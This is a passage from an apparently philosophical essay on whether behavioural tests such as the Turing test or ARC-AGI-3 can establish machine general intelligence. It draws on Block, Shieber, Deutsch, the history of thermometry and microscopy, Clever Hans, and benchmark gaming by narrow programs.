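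This difference in growth separates methods that could work on real hardware from those that could not. If a program can hold a long, unrestricted conversation on a real computer, it must be using some regularity in language or in the world to avoid listing everything. That doesn't prove it is intelligent, because the regularities might be shallow. Aaronson also points out how hard it is to prove that a passing program would need any particular amount of time or memory. So we can rule out the full table, but no theorem rules out a collection of tricks that needs little time or memory.

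### A refuted definition and a surviving test

Block anticipated the objection about size. He replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, and that a definition fails if it is logically possible for an unintelligent machine to meet it, even if nobody could build one.

Shieber accepts this, and adds that he hasn't shown the test to be sufficient, since some other argument against it might succeed. He claims only that Block's machine gives us no practical reason to doubt that a machine that passes is intelligent. This is compatible with Block's argument, which refutes a definition of intelligence rather than the use of a test. Shieber's result is more useful for judging an actual machine, because it almost completely removes one source of false positives.

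Block suggested two ways a machine like his might exist. The first is that matter might be infinitely divisible, in which case the whole list could fit into a space the size of a human head. Shieber answers that, however finely matter divides, physics limits how much information any region can hold according to its surface area.

Block's other suggestion, that a machine could combine a fairly small set of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's, is harder to dismiss. Its replies wouldn't need to be perfect, because it only has to match real people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. Block admits that tricks only postpone the explosion in size, but he thinks they might postpone it for long enough. Shieber's calculation doesn't apply to such a hybrid, because it doesn't try to store every conversation. Whether one could withstand expert questioning depends on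 how good the tricks and the judges are, so it is an empirical question about what narrow means can achieve.

Another of Block's examples needs no impossible hardware. A man called Jones plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves on the other's board. Block had heard that someone really did this. Shieber gives a six-line program that does the same with two Turing tests, sending each judge's remarks to the other. Both judges would have an excellent conversation, and the program would understand none of it. The judges could prevent this by testing the machine separately and controlling what it is connected to. They would need to know something about the test arrangements, but nothing about how the machine thinks.

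Shieber similarly argues that a judge who keeps to topics the machine has been prepared for can produce a transcript that looks just like a genuine pass. Only the judge knows whether the questions were free, so anyone else reading the published transcript has to trust the judge.

Dennett suggested redefining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids an exponential explosion. Block replied that this accepts psychologism, because it adds a condition about what happens inside the machine. It does, but Shieber shows that a judge can check this condition from outside, since a machine that keeps replying sensibly for longer than the largest possible list would allow cannot be using one. So even if the verdict depends on the mechanism, we may be able to learn enough about the mechanism from behaviour.

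Block also imagined machines that would satisfy the repaired definition. One uses a complete theory of your psychology to work out what you would say. He called this machine "arguably" unintelligent. That is much harder to accept than his verdict on the list, because this machine would track every step of your thinking. Shieber reports that Block later said the claim went too far.

Some philosophers doubt even the verdict that the lookup table is unintelligent. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) insists that the table must be exhaustive, without relying on unspecified tricks, and that it must not come from sentient beings acting out a reply to every input. A computer model of a human mind could still have generated the entries. The table would then be an optimised version of the model, and anyone willing to credit the model with thoughts should be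 willing to credit the table with them too. Block holds that the table's origin makes no difference. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by cosmic accident, because its processing is so elementary. It is hard to know how far to trust anyone's intuitions, including Block's, about an object too large to fit in the universe.

### Memorising and knowing

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to state exactly what is wrong with the list. He defines the "intelligence density" of a system S as

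I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

Here C(S) is the system's description length, the size of the program and data needed to specify it. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce, where two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't help to describe the other more briefly. A system memorises if its description has to grow with the number of outputs, and knows a subject if its description stays the same size while the number of outputs grows without limit.

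Multiplication shows how a look-up table differs from a general method. A table of single-digit products has 100 entries and takes about 700 bits. A table with 100 rows and 100 columns has a hundred times as many entries and still can't multiply larger numbers. The method taught at school combines the small table with about 100 bits of rules for carrying and splitting numbers into digits, and those 800 bits are enough to multiply numbers of any length. There are about 10^(2n) pairs of n-digit numbers, so log₂ N is about 6.6n and the method's density is about 6.6n/800. This density rises without limit as the numbers get longer, while the density of a look-up table falls towards zero.

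According to Shieber (2004), Dowe and Hajek had already suggested in 1998 that a machine taking the Turing test should also have to be compact, with a program and data that are small relative to its performance. Choi looks at how the size grows instead, so something as large as a brain or a language model can still count as knowing, and he says that both do.

Oddly, by this criterion an electronic circuit that adds numbers doesn't know addition, because longer numbers need a bigger circuit, but a short program that does the same sums does. The formula also doesn't measure whether the outputs are correct. Choi concedes that a source of truly random numbers technically meets the criterion, so someone has to check the answers separately. A program that can only multiply counts as knowing multiplication. The criterion is useful for distinguishing generalising from memorising within one subject,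 but general intelligence also requires a system to cope with subjects it wasn't prepared for.

An outsider probably couldn't apply the criterion as stated. A judge at a keyboard can't look up the size of a model's files, as a developer can. Independence also depends on the length of the shortest program that produces an output, the same quantity that makes Legg and Hutter's formula impossible to calculate. Choi replies that judges approximate this length, and that more capable judges do so better. His practical test is to set a problem too large for stored answers to be plausible, and then check whether the system gets from each step to the next by a short, regular rule.

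In the simpler case of multiplication, we can rule out a lookup table without opening the machine. There are nearly 10^80 pairs of forty-digit numbers, about one for every atom in the observable universe, so a machine that correctly multiplies several pairs chosen at random can't be looking up the answers.

Task size is harder to fix in conversation. Choi measures it for a language model by the number of tokens the model generates, but nobody can say in advance how many tokens a good explanation of quantum entanglement needs. The judge has to decide afterwards whether each step followed from the last and whether the model stopped in the right place, which is much the same assessment a Turing test judge already makes. No finite test can show that a system would keep succeeding as the tasks grew without limit. A tester who can't see inside a machine can use Choi's idea to rule out pure memorising,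 as Shieber did, but can't measure the machine's intelligence density.

### Deutsch's objection

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a more sweeping objection in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that judging whether a machine is a genuine AI always depends on an explanation of how it works. He thinks the search for a purely behavioural criterion rests on a mistake about knowledge. In his view, scientists start from a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise and test them, rather than extracting theories from data. A conversation transcript is only data, and a judge who concludes from it that the machine is intelligent has assumed some explanation of where the replies came from. If the programmers created the knowledge in the replies, as with Block's list, the machine deserves no credit.

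Deutsch is probably right that every verdict involves an explanation, but this separates him from Moor less than it seems to. Shieber points out that Moor's argument is really an inference to the best explanation: the machine converses well, and intelligence would explain why. Douglas Stalker, an early critic, answered that a better explanation was that the machine was following a computational procedure.

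A more important question is how detailed the explanation has to be. "It can't be reading from a list, because no list could be long enough" is a partial explanation of how a machine works, and a judge can establish it through conversation. We also explain what people say by their beliefs and reasons, though we know almost nothing about their neurons. If Deutsch accepts an explanation at that level, a black-box test can provide much of the evidence for it. If he wants a full account of the mechanism, he faces Moor's objection about other people.

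Deutsch's own account of how we judge people suggests he doesn't think we need to know the full mechanism. He says we know that people are general intelligences "by telling their story", as quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He thinks human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, which he contrasts with mechanically translating a motivation into an action, or a prompt into an output.

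At a public conversation, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Deutsch to suppose that a future model, GPT-8, worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which would reconcile quantum theory with Einstein's theory of gravity. In his example, the model could also explain why it had chosen that problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder, Deutsch said that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates the conversation to 24 September 2025.

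This seems to concede that behaviour can be enough. The theory and the story would both be outputs, and Altman's case doesn't require anyone to look inside the model. Physicists could check the theory without knowing how the model had found it. They could also be confident that the model hadn't memorised the answer, because nobody had known it before. Shieber's argument similarly uses the length of the conversation to rule out memorisation.

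Deutsch could reply that the story would convince him because it is an explanation, and that he never required the explanation to come from an engineer. But a model could give a fluent account of why it chose a problem even if someone had assigned it. Choi notes that a language model generates an explanation of its answer the same way it generated the answer, without tracing its own activations. He thinks people are much the same, since they give reasons without reporting on their neurons. Investigators would therefore need to check the story, and they could check some of it against records of what the model had been asked to do and what it had tried before reaching the solution. Those records go beyond the model's final answers, but they do not explain its mechanism.

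Deutsch's answer therefore allows a verdict based on a machine's achievements and a credible history, before anyone understands in detail how it works. It also sets a higher standard than general intelligence requires. A machine that could master any task people gave it, but never chose its own problems, would have general intelligence and still fail Altman's test.

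## The view that an instrument can be trusted before it is understood

People who check a child for fever usually can't explain how the thermometer works, but nobody thinks it rash of them to call a doctor when it reads 40°C. Perhaps people could come to trust an intelligence test for machines in the same way, before anyone can explain why it tracks intelligence. In this analogy the test corresponds to the thermometer and the machine to the child, so the test is what people would trust without understanding. RIOT IQ (2025), a vendor of IQ tests, makes a similar comparison, arguing that questions can look unimportant and still measure intelligence, just as a thermometer measures temperature although it displays only mercury.

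The buyer has good reasons to trust the thermometer. The manufacturer vouches for it, and technicians have calibrated it, meaning they checked or adjusted it against cases whose true value they already knew. It gives about the same reading as other thermometers, and children with high readings have usually turned out to be ill.

Philosophers disagree about how much of this the buyer needs to know. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss the philosopher Ernest Sosa's argument that learning from what people tell us is a form of learning from instruments. Sosa thinks we gain knowledge in both cases because the source is in fact reliable, and we don't first have to work out that it is. His "man in the street" relies on GPS devices and atomic watches with hardly any idea of what they depend on.

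Freiman and Miller reply that an instrument is reliable only if people design it well, use it correctly, and keep calibrating and maintaining it. Even the best atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates, so the official second comes from a weighted average of several, and their keepers recalibrate any clock that drifts too far. Freiman and Miller also quote the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who holds that relying on a thermometer is only as reasonable as the user's own grounds for relying on it, such as its track record or the manufacturer's reputation.

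If Sosa is right, someone could learn from a reliable test that a machine is intelligent without being able to defend the test. That wouldn't settle a public dispute like the one over Astra, where people also disagree about whether the tests are reliable. They need grounds they can show each other, and they lack some of the grounds a thermometer buyer has. Careful makers sometimes decline to vouch for their tests, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3. A record of success is hard to compile without agreement on what counts as success. For example, a benchmark might predict how useful a model will be at work, but a narrow system can also be very useful. Calibration and agreement between instruments look more promising, and scientists relied on both when thermometers were new.

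### How thermometry got started

In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that he couldn't find out what the degrees on any thermometer meant, because each maker kept his own standard. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's 2004 book of that name, begins with this complaint. The remedy was to find fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, such as ice melting and water boiling. A maker could mark the level of the liquid at each point, call the marks 0 and 100, and divide the space between them equally.

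This only moved the difficulty. To be sure that water always boils at the same temperature, one would seem to need a thermometer already. And even thermometers that agreed at both fixed points disagreed in between, depending on the liquid inside:

| Mercury | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0 | 22 | 44 | 70 | 100 |
| Water | 0 | 5 | 26 | 57 | 100 |

Chang calls the underlying difficulty the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means having to do with laws). Let X be the temperature and Y the height of the liquid in a thermometer. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from Y, which requires the law that connects them, X = f(Y). To discover or test f by experiment, we would have to know X as well as Y, but X is the quantity we are trying to measure.

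Intelligence testers face the same problem, with intelligence as X and a test score as Y. To learn how scores depend on intelligence, the tester would already need to know how intelligent the test-takers are.

The natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc tried to get round the problem in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water. On his scale, water boiled 80 degrees above melting ice, so equal amounts of boiling and ice-cold water should have settled at 40. In such a mixture, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, an alcohol one 33.7 and a water one 19.2. De Luc concluded that nature had given us mercury for making thermometers. But his calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. According to NYU's notes, the chemist John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, and the mineralogist René-Just Haüy's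 implied that they were cooler. An experiment to settle the matter would have required a thermometer they could trust.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing thermometers for consistency rather than accuracy. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of crystal glass read 360.5°C and one made with ordinary glass read 354°C. Air thermometers, which measure the pressure of trapped air, agreed much more closely. Regnault filled two of them with air at different densities, and up to about 340°C their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees. When he replaced the air in one with a different gas, the gap grew to almost three degrees.

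Regnault's comparison assumed only that a thing can't have two temperatures at once, so he didn't need a theory of heat. He even used mercury thermometers inside his apparatus to correct for a little air in the connecting tubes. Chang defends this because any error in the correction would have been small, and because the final check was whether the air thermometers agreed.

Regnault showed that air thermometers were consistent, but not that air expands evenly with temperature. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* stresses that he had no final proof even of consistency, since someone could always think of another condition to vary. Chang calls the larger process epistemic iteration. Scientists began with crude thermometers, used them to find their own flaws, built better ones, and used those as the standard for the next generation.

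An intelligence tester can use Regnault's test, with mixed results so far. Astra's best score on ARC-AGI-3 varied with the test setup by much more than Regnault's mercury readings varied with the glass. The tester could reply that a model with better memory and tools is a different system, as a person with a notebook differs from one without. That is reasonable, but then the score applies to the model and its setup together, and anyone who claims that Astra has general intelligence has to specify the setup.

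Consistency also can't settle which test to believe. Chang points out that Regnault's method would have given no answer if several types of thermometer had each been consistent but had given different readings from one another. Two benchmarks can easily have this problem, each giving the same scores on every run but ranking the same models in a different order.

### The microscope before Abbe

The microscope is an even better example of an instrument that people trusted before they understood it. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking supposes that nobody knew how a microscope works until the physicist Ernst Abbe explained it in 1873. People had assumed that it bends light much as a magnifying glass does. Abbe showed that the image depends on diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes through fine structures. Yet Hacking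 thinks people were right to believe much of what they had seen through microscopes before then. He also describes a later microscope that produced images of large molecules. Scientists first took these images for shadows and later attributed them to diffraction, but they kept trusting the images when the explanation changed.

Microscopists did run into trouble because they didn't understand their instruments. In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory. Hacking considers this perfectly sensible, because the lenses of the time mostly produced artefacts, the microscopist's version of false positives. These are features that come from the instrument or the preparation and not from the specimen. In the 1860s microscopists were still arguing about whether some globules they saw were part of living matter, and these turned out to be artefacts. Hacking describes three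 ways to rule out an artefact, none of which depends much on optical theory.

One way to test an instrument is to look at something whose structure you already know because you made it. Manufacturers draw a large grid in ink, put a letter in each square, shrink the drawing photographically and deposit metal on the result. Through a microscope, the tiny metal disc shows the same squares and letters. The grid looks the same through a dozen kinds of microscope that work in unrelated ways, which counters the objection that the test is circular because the manufacturers check their shrinking process with microscopes.

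Such agreement between different instruments is itself evidence. An electron microscope showed small dots, called dense bodies, in platelets from human blood. Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts. He mounted slices of platelets on lettered grids so that he could find the same spots under a fluorescence microscope. The dots were in the same places, and after about five minutes with the finished pictures Skaer saw that he had been wrong. One instrument passes electrons through the specimen and the other makes it glow, and Hacking says it would be "a preposterous coincidence" if both processes kept producing the same false pattern.

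The remaining way is to interfere with the specimen. A biologist pushes a fine glass needle into a cell while watching through the microscope, turns a screw, and sees fluid come out of the tip. If the biologist is clumsy, the cell bursts. When the image keeps changing as it should in response to the biologist's movements, it is hard to believe that it is an artifact of the lens.

### Trying the same checks on intelligence tests

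The nearest thing to a lettered grid would be a system built to have a specified level of general intelligence. This is easy at the bottom of the scale, where anyone can write a program like ELIZA, which everyone agrees isn't intelligent, and check that it fails the test. But nobody knows how to build a system to a chosen level higher up. Developers can train a larger model and expect it to be more capable, but they usually find out how capable by testing it. People are the obvious examples of general intelligence, but nobody built them to a specification, and a test that distinguishes people from simple programs may still give the wrong result for a language model. Attempts to calibrate intelligence tests have to start with systems or people for which the right result is agreed before the test begins.

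Agreement between instruments supports a result only if the instruments would go wrong in different ways. Two sets of written questions are less independent than an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope, because the same training text may help a system with both sets. A long conversation with an expert judge, a set of unfamiliar games and several months of running a small business would be a better combination. A system might get through each of these by narrow means, but it would probably need different means for each, and somebody would have had to supply them all. If a system did well at all three, it would begin to look like a preposterous coincidence, in Hacking's sense, that separate narrow means had succeeded every time.

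Even then, the agreement would show only that the tests were detecting something in the system. Hacking says that Skaer's pictures proved the dense bodies were real but did not show what they were, which was a question for biochemists. He also recalls a 1947 *Life* magazine cover that presented an electron micrograph as the first photograph of the gene. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent later said that the caption made no sense, because so little was known then about what a gene is. High scores on very different tests might likewise reflect something real that it is too early to call "general intelligence".

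Testers can also interfere with a machine, by taking away its notes, shortening its memory or giving it more time, and see whether the score changes as they expect. This can catch a test that isn't responding to the machine's abilities at all. For example, if a model's score stays the same when half of each question is hidden, the model may have memorised the answers. But to show that the score tracks general intelligence, a tester would have to change a system's general intelligence without changing its other abilities, and nobody knows how to do that.

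### The experimenters' regress

The sociologist Harry Collins doubts that checks like these can settle the matter when both the instrument and what it is supposed to detect are in dispute. His main example is the search for gravitational waves, ripples in space and time that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them with large metal bars, which should vibrate when a wave passes. Collins (2016), in *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, recalls that in 1972, at the peak of the controversy, he began interviewing the physicists involved.

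Six other experiments failed to find the waves. This might mean that Weber was wrong or that the other detectors weren't good enough. A good detector finds the waves if they are there and finds nothing if they aren't. But to know whether the waves are there, physicists need a good detector. Collins calls this circle the experimenters' regress. He argues that scientists have no formal rule for deciding when an instrument is working properly, so they escape the circle by a kind of negotiation, in which careers and interests play a part.

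We can easily construct the same circle for general intelligence. A good test passes the machines that have it and fails those that don't, but we need a good test to know which machines have it. Someone convinced that Astra lacks general intelligence can take its high scores as proof that the tests are too easy, while someone convinced that it has general intelligence can take them as a sign that the tests work.

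Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replies that physicists escaped the circle by ordinary good reasoning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), he describes calibration as checking that an apparatus can reproduce known phenomena. Someone with a new spectrometer, an instrument that splits light into its wavelengths, can point it at hydrogen and see whether the familiar lines appear. Weber's critics similarly fed pulses of known energy into their detectors. They could detect the pulses, while Weber's method of analysis could not. They also exchanged data and programs with one another, and reanalysed their own results by Weber's preferred method in case their own was missing the waves. They still found none.

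Weber's work had other problems. He admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he once reported coincidences between data sets recorded four hours apart. According to Nautilus, physicists had reached a consensus by 1975 that he had not substantiated his claim.

Collins answers that the pulses were only a stand-in for gravitational waves, so anyone determined to defend Weber could deny that they were a fair one. On his Cardiff University page, he says that Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept the calibration. Perhaps he could have, but he would have needed a reason to refuse, and he would still have had to explain the four-hour gap. Franklin seems right that the critics had much better evidence. He also concedes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, that this case was "not at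 all typical", because in most experiments there is little reason to doubt the stand-in signal.

An intelligence test for machines is closer to the atypical case. The physicists had a theory of what a gravitational wave should do to a metal bar, so they could argue about whether a pulse of energy did roughly the same thing. Testers who use people as a stand-in for machines have no comparable theory of how the way people answer questions relates to the way machines do. If a sceptic says that a test validated on people gives no information about language models, the testers can't refute this by calculation, as a physicist might. They can still ask for a specific reason, such as a known trick that works for models and not for people, and a sceptic who can't give one is in much the same position as someone defending Weber after 1975.

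Later physicists also tested themselves. Collins (2011) describes a group that spent 18 months deciding what to say about an apparent signal, knowing that colleagues might have planted it to see how they would react. A planted signal tests both the equipment and the people who interpret its readings. The organiser of a Turing test could test the judges in the same way by secretly including a simple program or a second person, but this would only show how the judges handled kinds of contestant that the organiser already understood.

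### Where the comparison with thermometers fails

Regnault's successors eventually found out what his thermometers were measuring. From 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the theory of heat engines to define temperature without reference to mercury, air or any other substance. Physicists could then work out how far each thermometer departed from the true value and why. Today's buyer doesn't understand the thermometer but benefits from the knowledge of people who do. Nobody has a comparable understanding of tests of general intelligence. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the field has no general theory of measurement and likens it to "a sort of wild-west" in which results from different tests can't be compared.

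Some researchers think the theory has to come first. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that to infer a capability from a benchmark score, testers need a theory of what the capability is and how it relates to other capabilities, along with reasons to find the theory plausible. Their test items must also represent what the theory says should be measurable. Nobody in the early days of thermometry could have inferred temperatures by this standard, so that standard is too strict as a condition for trusting an instrument at all. But without a theory, early thermometry supported only modest claims. Regnault could say that air thermometers were consistent and the best available for high temperatures. Similarly, testers could say that an intelligence test gives stable scores and predicts certain kinds of performance, which is a much weaker claim than that AGI has arrived.

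Theories of intelligence do exist. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) defines intelligence as raising the probability of outcomes that are possible but would be rare if nature simply took its course. Its proposed scale runs from passive matter through feedback controllers, such as thermostats, to language models, people and beyond. Legg and Hutter propose a quite different definition, a formula that adds up rewards across environments. Physicists, by contrast, had an independent reason to adopt Thomson's definition of temperature, because it connected with a large body of experiments on heat and gases.

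The lack of fixed points may be harder to overcome. People can agree that ELIZA belongs near the bottom of any scale and that a typical adult has general intelligence, but there are no agreed points in between. A mercury thermometer and a water thermometer agree at 0 and 100, but when the mercury one reads 50, the water one reads 26. Similarly, two intelligence tests could both place ELIZA and an adult correctly and still disagree badly about a model between them.

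A claim that a model has reached "human level" also depends partly on which people the testers chose for comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) warns that even large international school tests, such as PISA, don't fully represent how much education and mental development vary around the world.

Tests of intelligence above human level have nothing to calibrate against. The potter Josiah Wedgwood had a similar problem. His kilns were far too hot for a mercury thermometer, so he measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool. Chang, as quoted in NYU's notes, judges that each of the critics' methods was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other. Tests for machines that outperform every person may also have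 to rely on such agreement.

This view assumes that intelligence, like temperature, can be measured on a single scale. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls this the linear model and notes that people often take it for granted when they discuss AI progress. Water has one temperature whatever it is used for, but a machine can prove theorems better than nearly anyone and still be poor at office work. If such abilities don't rise and fall together, a single score would be an average that depended on which tasks the tester included. A pass mark would then reflect a decision about which abilities matter most, and better calibration wouldn't remove the need for that decision.

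Finally, developers know which tests people will use to judge their models and can prepare their models for them. Water at 60°C behaves the same whether or not anyone plans to measure it, so a thermometer that was accurate last year is good evidence about the water this year. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that unlimited training data lets developers reach any level of skill at a task, which hides how well the system generalises. A test may therefore lose its validity as it becomes well known. Testers can respond by writing tasks that no developer has seen, but a new set of tasks is to some extent a new instrument, and they would have to check it before relying on the old one's record.

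## Can a narrow system pass a test of general ability?

Systems that lack general ability have passed tests of it in several different ways. Test designers need to distinguish these, because a precaution against one may do nothing to prevent another.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Clever Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, and some leading experts on animal behaviour at first agreed that he could. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then ran controlled trials, which he began by sending von Osten away in case he was secretly giving Hans the answers (Amusing Planet, *Clever Hans*, 2020). Hans still answered correctly when other people questioned him, so fraud wasn't the explanation.

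Pfungst next made sure that nobody knew the answer. Von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Neither man had heard the other's number, so neither could give the total away. When nobody knew the answer, Hans got 3 of 31 questions right. According to the podcast Skeptoid, he was right 94% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and 10% of the time when the questioner didn't.

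According to Macmillan's *Lessons from Clever Hans*, people naturally lowered their heads a little to watch the horse's hoof after asking a question, and Hans took this as the signal to start tapping. When he reached the right number, they unintentionally made some small movement or changed expression, and he stopped. Hans failed when Pfungst fitted him with blinders.

Neither harder questions nor more judges would have exposed Hans. He could have given cube roots as easily as sums if someone he could see knew the answer, and every new questioner unintentionally gave him the same signal. Making a test harder doesn't help when the subject can get the answer from someone else, which is a problem for the view that a sufficiently demanding test is enough. Pfungst's trials still support black-box testing, because he found the trick by changing what Hans could see and what the questioner knew,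 without any theory of the horse's brain.

A user who keeps rephrasing a question until a language model answers correctly may be guiding the model to the answer, as the questioners did with Hans. The same precaution applies, so someone who doesn't know the answers should ask the questions, and someone else should mark the replies.

### An IQ test and 960 lines of code

A program can also pass because its author has anticipated the types of question. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a Perl program of about 960 lines. It identifies the type of question from keywords such as "number" and "sequence", then runs a routine for that type. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it checks for a constant difference, a constant ratio, a list of powers and a few other patterns, and answers 19. Another routine handles puzzles that ask for letters to finish one word and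 start the next. For "wi" and "nt", it searches a word list until it finds something like "se", which makes "wise" and "sent".

The program could not answer most other types of question, including picture puzzles, odd-one-out questions and questions about directions. Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average mark for guessing on these, so it got a fifth of a mark for a picture puzzle with five options. They also had to retype most of the questions into a format it could read. Even so, it averaged 96.27 over twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100. On eight tests by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, it scored between 95 and 112.5.

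The program scored only 59 and 60 on two of the other tests, and did worst when questions relied on general knowledge and language. A gap of fifty points between tests would be very odd in a person, but a tester who used only Eysenck's tests would not have seen it. Keeping the questions secret wouldn't have helped much either. As Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) point out in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, the program passed tests it had not seen before. Its author only needed to know what types of question to expect.

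The program was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester, and nobody involved thought it was intelligent. Its purpose was to show that ordinary IQ tests are unsuitable for machines. A person who is good at number series is usually good at many other mental tasks, so we can learn a lot about the person from a few series. This connection doesn't hold for a program, which may contain only a routine for number series.

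Giving the questions a mathematical basis didn't solve the problem. In 1998 Hernández-Orallo helped devise the C-test, a set of sequences graded, like Legg and Hutter's environments, by the length of the shortest program that could generate them. People's scores on the C-test correlated strongly with their IQ scores, but the Perl program did slightly better than people.

In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman challenged computers to take a new set of intelligence tests that he and his colleagues would compile. He had in mind Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo had no doubt that psychologists could find questions that an average person would pass and the Perl program would fail. But a programmer could then add more routines, the psychologists would need new questions, and the cycle would repeat. Websites have the same contest with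 spammers over CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that visitors must type to prove they are human. CAPTCHAs separate people from the machines of the day, but nobody considers them a measure of intelligence. A test made of IQ questions chosen because current machines fail them might also separate people from machines without measuring intelligence.

### Word statistics and leaked answers

A system can learn shortcuts from data, so nobody has to write a routine for each type of question. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2011 partly to prevent such shortcuts. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "small" replaces "big", "it" means the suitcase. Anyone who has packed a suitcase gets both right, but a program that only counts which words tend to occur together should get one wrong, because the two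 sentences share nearly all their words.

By 2019 language models were answering about 90% of the original questions correctly, but they still made elementary common-sense mistakes elsewhere. This is partly because good questions of this type are hard to write. In "The doctor treated the patient because he was ill", the word "ill" goes with "patient" far more often than with "doctor", so word statistics alone give the right answer. A tester can expose this shortcut by changing the sentence to "The patient sent the doctor home because he was ill". The doctor is now probably the one who is ill, but a program that relies on the association will still choose the patient.

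A model may also do well on a test because its training data included the questions and answers. The original challenge had fewer than three hundred questions, and they were available on the web, where developers get much of their training text. Testers can check for leaked answers by changing the details of each question, or by writing new questions of the same type, and seeing how far the score falls.

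ARC Prize allows a rough comparison of this sort, because it publishes some of its ARC-AGI-3 games and hides others. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the published games in July 2026 and 7.8% on the hidden ones. The model may have learned something from the published games, or the hidden ones may be harder. To find out, testers would have to give both sets to people too. If people found them equally hard, the model's familiarity with the published games would be the likelier explanation.

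### Building a machine for the test

Developers can also design a system specifically to pass a test. The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong thought this ruined the Turing test in practice. His 2013 essay *The flawed Turing test* starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to optimize for it.

Armstrong imagines a school inspector who has to judge the all-round education of some 14-year-olds. They talk knowledgeably about the factions of the French Revolution, answer quickly on prime numbers, and can play pieces from *The Magic Flute* passably. The inspector is about to approve the school when he discovers that he asks much the same questions everywhere and that the principal was expecting them. For three years the pupils have studied only eighteenth-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas. They clearly have some ability,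 but the inspector no longer knows how well educated they are.

He then imagines an AI built to track rats across a city, in a world where nobody has heard of the Turing test. If this AI passed the test, he would conclude that it was very likely intelligent, since its designers had no reason to give it conversational tricks. The same conversation would be much weaker evidence of intelligence if it came from a program built to pass the test.

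In the detector example, if preparing a system for the test lifts the false positive rate from 10% to 50%, a pass raises an even chance of general intelligence to about 66% instead of 90%. Preparation may also help generally intelligent systems, but raising their hit rate from 95% to the maximum of 100% would only bring the figure to 67%. The transcript could be identical with or without preparation, so a judge needs to know how the system was developed to decide how strong the evidence is.

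Armstrong expected that the first machines to pass would be "super-chatterbots", good at chat and nothing else. If asked for a plan, they would produce one that sounded good but failed. Language models fall somewhere between these and the rat tracker. Their developers trained them to predict text and then to be useful, without Turing's game in mind, but predicting what people write is much closer to that game than tracking rats is. They also turned out to be good at much more than chat, including writing working software.

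Armstrong's remedy is to test machines in varied ways that their designers haven't planned for, and to keep the tests secret. Researchers already do something like this when they judge a system on data held back from its training. Armstrong wants to go further, by changing the rules halfway through or demanding something outside the agreed format. In the discussion below the essay, he suggests having a chatbot do calculus, a calculus program do music and a music program chat.

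One commenter replied, much as Dennett might have, that Turing had already provided for this by letting the judge ask about anything. The commenter suggested asking whether a big toe or a 747 is heavier, and then whether a symphony or a sonnet is heavier. A programmer might prepare for either question. The judge then asks which of the two questions was better for catching a computer. To have an answer ready, the programmer would have had to prepare for every pair of questions.

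This is a good reply to anyone who builds a machine out of stored answers. Armstrong's follow-up, *General intelligence test*, suggests that the range of conversations people actually have may not be so vast, and that the internet contains so many examples that clever statistics might cover most of it. He also points out that describing an action well is often much easier than performing it. A judge can ask how to run a shop, for example, but won't find out whether the shop would have made money.

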